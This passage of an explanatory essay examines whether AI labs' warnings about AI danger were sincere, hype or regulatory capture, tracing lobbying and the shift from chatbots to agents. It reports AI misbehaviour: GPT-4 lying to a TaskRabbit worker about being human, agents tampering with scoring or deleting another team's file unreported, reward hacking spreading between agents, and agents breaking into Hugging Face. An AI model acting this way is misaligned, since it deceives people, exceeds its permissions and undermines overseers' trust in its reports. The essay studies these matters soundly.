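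Vinsel had mostly meant journalists and academics who repeated the industry's promises as threats. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode featuring him, applied the idea to AI. When a lab's chief executive gives the warning, the company supplies both the hype and the criticism. Andreessen also suspected vanity. He quoted John von Neumann's remark that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin", made after the physicist Robert Oppenheimer agonised in public over the atomic bomb.

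Gebru told Merchant's readers that one of the biggest harms of language models came from the claim that they have "human-competitive intelligence". People who believe it may trust a chatbot with decisions that it makes badly. Deborah Raji, another researcher on AI's harms, told The Atlantic that people listened to Altman even though what he said had little connection with how those harms occur. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* made a similar case against promises, arguing that constant assurances that AGI is just over the horizon tilt many debates about AI's effects on society. Bender was still criticizing the companies' warnings in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported that she told the BBC they were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

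A warning is criti-hype only if its claims are inflated, as Murphy's were. But after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people who warned about AI's power had at least one substantiated example.

### The White House accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 the charge of shutting out rivals came from the government itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). This description was nearly the opposite of what Altman had told the Senate in 2023. Clark thought people had to acknowledge that the creature was real before they could tame it.

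David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His colleague Sriram Krishnan complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to regulate the whole country through California.

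Ng and LeCun had criticised most of the large labs together, largely over rules that had not yet been passed, while Sacks focused on Anthropic and on state laws that were already appearing. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major lab to support SB 53, which had recently become law and required leading developers to disclose more about their work.

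SB 53 is a poor example of a law meant to shut out small companies, because it treats them more lightly than large ones. Amodei had told KQED that he liked this about the bill (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). He said the company didn't want to hold back competitors, or even to be accused of it. Sacks's complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules was a better argument, since a start-up that sells its product everywhere might have to pay lawyers to study dozens of different laws. But it would face that cost whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting SB 53.

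Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company's principles included "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Albergotti (2025) offered a more disinterested defence in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

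Anthropic reported that AI had carried out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and Senator Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then accused the company of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would drive out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

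By July 2026 the labs were asking for something closer to Altman's original licences. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of all three labs wanted outside testing of the most powerful models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that, like the regulator that certifies aircraft, would have the power to block releases from the day it opened. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body with government oversight and voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios noted that the labs already had the lawyers and security teams for such a process, but start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

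The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against these plans than against SB 53, because a company that needs approval before it can release a model has to cover its costs while it waits. But the labs did not all oppose open models. Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting them, organised by Nvidia's Jensen Huang the same month, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

In August Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the accusation. Amodei wrote, in response to criticism of Anthropic made on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, that the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies whose revenue or spending on training was below a certain level. Sacks was not persuaded. He called a regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", after the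 state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits while models were tested.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, accepted that large firms usually comply with regulation more easily, but doubted that this settled the matter. Restaurant chains probably handle food safety rules better than family restaurants, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is encouraging, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, and few companies could train one even without regulation.

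### The essays of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said the fear among AI's builders was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Within about a month, critics in *Jacobin*, Zeteo and *Fortune* had again called such warnings hype.

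Two articles from 2026 put more emphasis on investors than Merchant had. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued in Zeteo that predictions of disaster generated press coverage and impressed potential investors, while the companies themselves posed a greater threat by damaging the environment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering public share offerings that might value them at a trillion dollars. He thought only an extraordinarily powerful technology could justify so much capital.

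This fixes a weakness in Merchant's argument. Talk of what AI may become is more relevant to investors, who are paying for future profits, than to businesses buying a chatbot, which want to know what it can do now. But investors don't want a government to shut a company down, and employees who say that its product may kill everyone make a shutdown more likely.

The essays also relied little on accusations of insincerity. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. Serazio thought the warnings could be both alarm and advertising, and called them part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Calo had made a similar concession in 2023, when he wrote that most of the signatories he knew were genuinely concerned. By 2026 that concession had become central to the charge, so evidence that the lab leaders were sincere would no longer be enough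 to answer it.

The charge that the warnings were advertising becomes hard to test if a warning can be advertising whatever the speaker intends, because almost anything a company says about its product's power might then count. Supporters of the charge would need to show that the warnings changed what customers or investors did.

Seymour also attacked the warnings themselves. He argued that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that people who fear superintelligence mistake a pattern in the model's behaviour for its cause. He may be right that models have no such goals, but models still broke into Hugging Face in July.

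He was more persuasive when he argued that the labs use the risk to justify building AI. The safety commentator Liron Shapira had made a similar complaint in 2025, in a debate that Albergotti described. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but accused the company of "tractability washing". He meant that by building AI while promising to make it safe, Anthropic made the problem look manageable, and so made it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

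## Does the line between tool and future system hold?

The companies' defence holds only if the chatbots they sold in 2023 really differed from the systems they feared. Altman described three features of GPT-4 that would distinguish it from those systems. He told ABC News that it "waits for someone to give it an input", and he told the Senate that people had a great deal of control over it and that it was good at "tasks, not jobs". Anyone can check these claims for GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 and for the products on sale in December 2026.

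| Altman's claim | GPT-4 in spring 2023 | Leading products in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It waits for input | True of the model and of ChatGPT, but other programs could keep it running after one instruction | False of agents such as OpenAI's Dots, which look for things to do; still true of an ordinary chat |
| People control it | Largely true of stopping it and choosing its uses, less true of what it would say | Users can usually approve, pause or stop an agent, but agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal |
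| It does tasks, not jobs | Mostly true, and the tasks were short | Some tasks would take a person days; projects of several weeks were probably still too hard in June |

### GPT-4 in a loop

A model such as GPT-4 is different from the products people build on it. The model on its own calculates nothing until it receives text, but that text doesn't have to come from a person.

Nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services for tasks such as looking up flights or filling a grocery basket. It was extending them to all paying subscribers around the time of the Senate hearing. A person still had to ask, but ChatGPT could now do things outside the conversation.

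Auto-GPT, which appeared at the end of March, removed most of the need for a person to write prompts. A user typed in a goal, such as researching the market for waterproof shoes. The program sent GPT-4 the goal and a list of available commands, and prompted it for a plan and a next step. If GPT-4 chose a web search, Auto-GPT ran the search, added the results to its next message and prompted GPT-4 again. GPT-4 still responded only to input, but after the first message that input came from a program.

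By default, Auto-GPT required the user to authorise each command. A setting called continuous mode turned this off, and the program's documentation warned that it could be dangerous. In April somebody used this mode to run a version called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up powerful bombs and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. Auto-GPT often repeated steps without making progress, even on harmless tasks. Without a user approving each command, GPT-4 was safe in these loops mainly because it was bad at long tasks.

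Marcus raised the subject in his opening statement to the Senate, shortly before Altman called GPT-4 a tool. In Hendrix's transcript, he says that plug-ins had "quickly led others to develop something called AutoGPT" and that it might have drastic consequences for security. He was slightly wrong about the history, because Auto-GPT used OpenAI's standard API and did not need plug-ins. His point was still a good one, because Altman's description fitted GPT-4 but not software that people were already running on it.

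### The test before release

OpenAI knew about this possibility because the Alignment Research Center had put GPT-4 in a similar loop before its release. OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card, the safety report it published with the model.

The testers let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether such a program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself to other machines and make itself harder to shut down. They also tested it on some of the skills this would require, such as tricking a particular person with a fake email and setting up a language model on a new server.

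The system card describes GPT-4 as "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources, though it did better at some of the steps involved. In one test it had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A researcher acted as its web browser and carried out the clicks it asked for.

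The result supports Altman, since testers looked for dangerous autonomy and did not find it. But they worked with early versions of GPT-4 and could not train it further for the tasks. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, which might have improved its performance on the tasks. In his written testimony, Altman fairly cited the test as evidence that OpenAI took outside checks seriously, but the test was poor support for the idea that GPT-4 was safe because it acted only when people prompted it.

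### Bing and the two kinds of control

That February, the public had seen an early example of how hard a chatbot can be to control. Microsoft had opened one in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, and later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. In a long conversation with Roose, the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

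The chatbot responded only to input and had no means of carrying out a threat. Microsoft quickly dealt with the problem by limiting each conversation to five exchanges. So people could control the chatbot by restricting it or switching it off, but neither Microsoft nor the users could reliably make it behave as they wanted. When Altman spoke of "a great deal of control", he went on to mention how people used GPT-4, which is a more modest claim than saying its makers could predict what it would do.

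### A point along a continuum

The continuum OpenAI described in "Planning for AGI and beyond" is hard to reconcile with a sharp line between tools and dangerous systems. If each product is a little closer to AGI than the last, there is no reason to expect a clear point at which one becomes the other.

That does not necessarily defeat the defence. Blood alcohol is also a continuum, but a legal limit for drivers works because breathalysers can measure it and decades of crash data link those measurements to danger. OpenAI had neither a comparable measure nor comparable data for AI. The essay acknowledged that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models might shift "at some point" and promised that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly, but it gave no way to measure when that point had been reached.

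### Products that stopped waiting

OpenAI spent 2025 and 2026 adding to ChatGPT the features that Auto-GPT had attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) announced that ChatGPT could now complete jobs from start to finish on its own computer. One example was planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients.

A person still started the work. News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers* quotes OpenAI's assurance to users: "You're always in control." The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* mostly supports this. Users could pause or stop the agent at any time and had to take part in steps such as paying. But if the agent asked for guidance and the user did not reply, it could in some cases continue anyway.

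Two months later, ChatGPT lost the first feature, waiting for users to ask, when OpenAI introduced Pulse, which did research for users overnight and had suggestions ready in the morning. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported the view of Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, that this would help people "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". Simo's own essay, *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, called chat only a first step because "you still have to give specific instructions". Altman had offered ChatGPT's waiting as a reassurance in 2023, but Simo now treated it as a shortcoming.

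Pulse only gathered information, but Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can act on it. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* that they run on cloud computers and connect to thousands of apps. When OpenAI offered them to its $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, it promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they would take on "ongoing responsibilities" and "find ways to help before you ask".

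In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, though nobody told it to look at television prices that day. It then checks whether the shop matches lower prices and starts a refund request "once you approve". *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that American subscribers can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

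A Dot therefore lacks one half of what makes something a tool, because it acts without specific direction, but it keeps much of the other half. Much then depends on the approval button. In 2023 a person had to think of a request before a chatbot did anything, whereas a Dot's owner may only have to approve one that the Dot has already prepared.

### How often agents break the rules

Approval works only if agents respect the limits people set. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheated at ordinary tasks when working as agents. A cheating agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or cross a boundary to finish a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, described one agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still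 using and did not report it.

In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages each model's results over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google DeepMind's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of any model, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

The low scores support the developers' case, and also that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard this sort of misbehaviour as an engineering problem. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and is one of the most capable models in the world, so a more capable model need not be less obedient. Safety critics can point to the high scores, because a leading company sold a model that cheated more often than not, and a customer could not have guessed this from the company's name.

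Even at 0.8%, an agent that did ten tasks a day would cheat about 29 times a year, though everyday work may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios. Most of those cases would be trivial, but they matter for the reason given in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for this claim. In August 2026 Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

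Real users complain about agents too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour, and rated 41% of them negligible and 3.4% severe. Nobody verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. We also can't use them to calculate how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many tasks went well.

Agents that work together may be harder to control than one agent alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents used six leading models and could see a record of their teammates' work. 94% of agents cheated when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, and 34% still did when it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on a new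 problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one.

Vaid's agents knew that any work that passed the visible tests would count, which nearly invited cheating, and a third of them cheated before they had seen another agent do it. Still, the findings complicate any plan to control agents by catching their mistakes, because a supervisor who rejects bad work may also have to hide it from the other agents.

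Some of the misbehaviour reached the outside world, as in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (both 2026), that its models had affected real organisations during security tests. A chatbot that ignored its makers' wishes in 2023 could be rude to people, but by 2026 the same failing could amount to a break-in.

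### Low risk, for an uncomfortable reason

None of this has come close to causing a catastrophe, and outside reviewers think the chance that it will is still low, though their reasons are less reassuring.

The team that tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center later became METR, an independent non-profit. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

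The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR also had some evidence that favours ordinary controls. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its collection of cases from several companies, includes 25 that involved both overstepping and deception, but no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces. Routine monitoring could have caught them all if the companies had applied it. However, the October reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

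The review supports the developers' view of the level of risk in 2026, but the safety critics' view of what to expect next. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote it, had led the testing of GPT-4, and three and a half years later the main reason for thinking leading models safe was still that they were not yet capable of doing the worst things. A safety case based on models' limited abilities gets weaker with every better model, unless the developer replaces it. Anthropic's own risk rating has already risen slightly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and by August 2026 the company rated it "low".

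A second METR review considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research, one of the dangers the labs worry about most. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but concluded it was "plausible" that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its previous edition.

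There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance when the old wording turns out to measure the wrong thing. Crossing an early-warning threshold is also not a disaster, because the warning is meant to come early. But this case is about as favourable to the defence as possible. The developer was cautious, the threshold was written down, and outside experts could see private data, yet those experts still could not say with confidence which side of the threshold the models were on.

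### Tasks and jobs

Altman's third feature has held up best, though it was always a matter of degree. A job is largely a collection of tasks, and even Altman expected GPT-4 to replace some jobs entirely. The length of the tasks has changed most clearly since then.

METR measures what AI agents can do by how long the same tasks would take a skilled person. It later estimated that GPT-4 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five minutes. By early 2026, the task length at which the best agents succeeded about half the time was two days or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's work. That estimate has no clear upper limit because the tests included too few hard tasks.

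METR ran into the same problem in June 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" leading research projects lasting several weeks.

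A version of "tasks, not jobs" was still defensible in the summer of 2026, at least for the most demanding research work, but it had become much less reassuring. An AI system that can work unsupervised for two days can do a lot of damage before anyone checks on it, even if it could never do the whole job.

### Jack Clark's creature

The strongest attack on Altman's choice of words came from inside the industry. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave his speech about "a real and mysterious creature" at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, and David Sacks then accused him of fear-mongering. The speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), began with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He complained that some were spending a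 great deal of money to persuade the public that AI was "just a tool that will be put to work in our economy".

His main reason was that developers grow these systems more than they design them. They set up the conditions, supply enormous amounts of computing power and run tests to find out what they have made. He had watched new abilities appear this way for a decade. More recently, models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, had begun to show signs of recognising their own situation. He compared this to a hammer coming off the production line and saying that it is a hammer. He also pointed out that AI was already writing parts of the software used to build its successors.

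When the audience asked whether his argument needed AI to be truly self-aware, Clark answered that this was "not load-bearing at all", a point his critics often missed. In his view, a model that recognises its situation is worrying because its makers can't fully explain or predict the complicated processes inside it, whether or not it is conscious.

This puts Clark's position closer to Altman's than their slogans suggest. Altman denied that GPT-4 was a creature because he wanted to stop people from imagining that it had a self. Clark used the word to mean that the machine was hard to predict, and Altman had admitted in his written testimony that OpenAI could not anticipate every failure.

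If that is all Clark meant, "creature" is a poor word for it, because most people will take it to mean something with a will of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability tests, but it cautioned that this did not imply a human-like intention to deceive. One of Clark's own examples also counts against the word. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote about a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets, which scored more than finishing the race, and it kept doing this while its boat caught fire. Amodei told Clark that the boat "explains the safety problem". It does so very well, but the program was simple, nobody would mistake it for a creature, and it went wrong because people had rewarded the wrong thing.

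Clark also went too far when he said that anyone who doesn't believe in the creature is "guaranteed to lose". A company can limit an agent's access to its bank account without any view on what the agent is.

Legislators who took Clark's metaphor seriously might write stricter rules for AI companies than those who thought of AI as a hammer. In England and most of the United States, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. This counts against an objection others may raise, that the word lets companies off because a keeper seems less to blame for a wild animal's behaviour than a manufacturer does for a faulty product.

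### How long the description stayed true

Altman's description at the May 2023 hearing was broadly accurate for GPT-4, the model he named, but already inaccurate for Auto-GPT. ChatGPT responded only when prompted until Pulse arrived in September 2025. A year later, Dots could act through people's accounts. By then, Amodei's July 2023 warning to the Senate that passive systems would become more autonomous had come true. The loss of control remains partial and has no comparable date. The longest tasks agents can do have grown steadily from minutes to days.

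OpenAI deliberately gave up the first feature because an assistant that doesn't wait is a better product. The features did not disappear together when some model crossed a threshold. A reassurance based on a product's design lasts only while the company keeps that design, and Altman did not tell the senators how long OpenAI would keep it.

The labs can fairly reply that ChatGPT became more than a tool and the catastrophe they had warned of did not follow. This shows that the distinction between tools and agents was never the same as the one between safe and dangerous systems, and the developers' defence depends on the second. By late 2026 the companies had better tests for telling safe systems from dangerous ones than in 2023, but METR's reviewers could not say whether Anthropic's models had crossed even the early-warning threshold.

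## Did the companies' lobbying match their words?

Lobbying is better evidence of a company's position than speeches are, because a company that fights a bill is trying to change what it will have to do. A chief executive can praise regulation in a speech with almost no consequences. The three common explanations for the labs' warnings each lead us to expect different lobbying.

| Explanation | What the company should do | What would count against it |
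|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Support binding rules on dangerous models, even costly ones | Opposing a workable bill aimed at the dangers it describes |
| Shutting out rivals | Support licences and other fixed costs, and resist exemptions for small firms | Opposing licences, or backing a law that spares small firms |
| Ordinary resistance to regulation | Speak warmly of regulation, oppose actual bills and prefer voluntary promises | Supporting a bill that might pass |

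Altman's licensing proposal doesn't show whether OpenAI was worried or wanted to shut out rivals, since either motive might lead a company to ask for licences. How companies respond to bills that spare small firms is a better test. A company that refuses to support one bill may sincerely think it badly written, but refusing several in a row without offering a binding alternative is harder to excuse.

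### OpenAI in Brussels

In 2022 the European Union was writing its AI Act, which puts the strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. The maker of a high-risk system has to document how it works and let people oversee it. OpenAI was then selling GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything, so legislators had to decide whether OpenAI should meet these requirements just because some customer might use GPT-3 to rank applicants.

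OpenAI did not want the EU's AI Act to classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents that *Time* obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. According to the official record, three OpenAI employees raised this concern with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI, like other big technology companies, feared overregulation. The source added, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

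"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote in a seven-page white paper in September, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It asked for four main changes.

The first concerned the draft's exemption for companies that forbade high-risk uses in their instructions. A company would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI reasonably objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It wanted to delete the clause and exempt any company that forbade high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures". OpenAI believed it already did such things, so under its proposal it could have avoided the strict requirements by continuing its existing practice. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised the white paper for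 Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI also opposed a European Parliament amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it wrote text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". GPT-3 could write such text. OpenAI preferred to rely on another part of the Act, which required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI.

The other two requests were narrower. OpenAI wanted to be able to make safety fixes without a new official assessment each time, and accepted that a company should undo any fix that turned out to be harmful. That seems reasonable, since a company that finds its chatbot explaining how to make a bomb should not have to wait for an assessment before fixing it. OpenAI also wanted to keep the drafting of job advertisements and exam questions off the high-risk list, but agreed that AI that made hiring decisions belonged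 on it.

The text that the Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 largely met these wishes. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment about human-seeming text. Instead, it gave makers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties. They had to prevent their models from producing illegal content, disclose the use of copyrighted training material and assess risks. OpenAI told *Time* it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

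Microsoft, Google and the American government had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever applied a model to a high-risk task. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that the requirements would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", partly because a supplier may not know what its customers are doing. We can't tell how much OpenAI's seven pages added to this.

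OpenAI sent the white paper to Brussels two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, so the conflicting messages were not simultaneous. OpenAI relied on this gap in its reply to *Time*. A spokesperson said the company had commented on the 2022 draft because policymakers asked it to, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

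Altman's remark that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe is harder to excuse by its timing, because he made it eight days after the Senate hearing. He also said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, and he withdrew the remark two days later. The remark still does not contradict his testimony outright, because he had asked Congress for strict rules on future models, while the European rules also covered models OpenAI was already selling.

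OpenAI's omissions from the white paper are more telling. The company introduced itself as working towards AGI, which it defined in a footnote as "highly autonomous systems", and wrote that AGI needed oversight "beyond industry alone". It thought AGI might end in catastrophe, and it was writing to officials who were drafting the world's most ambitious AI law. Yet the white paper discussed job advertisements and did not mention extinction or ask for stricter rules on the more powerful models to come.

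This looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation than an attempt to shut out rivals, because strict requirements on every general-purpose model would have hurt smaller developers most. However, OpenAI's approach would have pushed compliance costs onto its customers. A start-up that built a recruitment program on GPT-3 would have had to satisfy the regulators itself, despite knowing far less than OpenAI about how the model worked.

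ChatGPT then changed the negotiations. Its popularity surprised the EU's legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The final Act, which became law in 2024, put duties on the makers of general-purpose models after all, with stricter ones for especially capable models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explained these duties to American companies. Every maker has to keep technical documentation, help businesses that build on its model to understand it, and publish a summary of its training material. Makers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

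The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that, so the strictest duties applied even to models no more powerful than one OpenAI was already selling in 2023. OpenAI had avoided the high-risk label, but it was still regulated. It stayed in Europe and, like Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice for such models. It now publishes the training summaries that the Act requires.

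### What the labs asked Washington for in 2023

In June 2023 the three labs gave quite different advice to a branch of the US Commerce Department that had asked how to hold AI companies to account. AI Impacts collected their responses.

OpenAI repeated its support for licensing the most capable future models. It also suggested placing licence requirements on the companies that supply computing power, which would make the rules harder to evade. Altman had told an interviewer in March that he would like to see "government auditors sitting in our buildings". These were specific proposals for binding rules that would have placed some burden on OpenAI.

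Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs confidentially with their government before starting them, but it did not ask for licences. It also wanted the law to require outside experts to test each advanced model by attacking it before release. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment. Anthropic asked for "robust but lightweight" audits, and wanted good outside testers to be available before testing became compulsory.

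Google and Google DeepMind answered jointly and opposed a new "Department of AI". They wanted existing regulators to handle AI in the industries they already oversaw, with technical advice from a central agency, and companies that used AI to assess the risks of their own uses. This approach is sensible for a bank's lending software, since bank regulators understand lending, but it is less suited to the danger described in the statement Hassabis had just signed, because no existing regulator was responsible for a model that might escape human control.

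Some of DeepMind's own researchers wanted more regulation. In July they published "Frontier AI regulation" with OpenAI employees and others. The paper concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed licences for deploying powerful models.

On July 21 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including all three labs. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to guard the models against theft, to share information about risks and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any on sale at the time, and the government could not fine anyone for breaking them. Signing does not show that a company was worried about AI, because one that only hoped to avoid a law would also have signed.

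### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a much better test. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, wanted developers to write and follow a safety plan, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and targeted "critical harms" such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Like the rules Altman had asked Congress for, it included safety standards and audits above a threshold, but it did not require a licence.

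OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make rules on matters of national security. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that their former boss, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill.

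Kwon's preference for federal rules was at least partly sincere, since Altman had taken his own proposal to Congress. But Congress had passed no such rules in the fifteen months since, and a company that feared catastrophe might have accepted a state law in the meantime. OpenAI's opposition also counts against the theory that it wanted to shut out rivals, because the bill's costs would have fallen on OpenAI and a few other rich companies, while a start-up that spent $20 million training a model would have been exempt.

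Google opposed the bill as well. In July, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators weakened it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and, broadly, to punish companies whose models caused a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write those rules well. The threat of a lawsuit might make a company more careful about cyberattacks, but it makes little sense as a safeguard against extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

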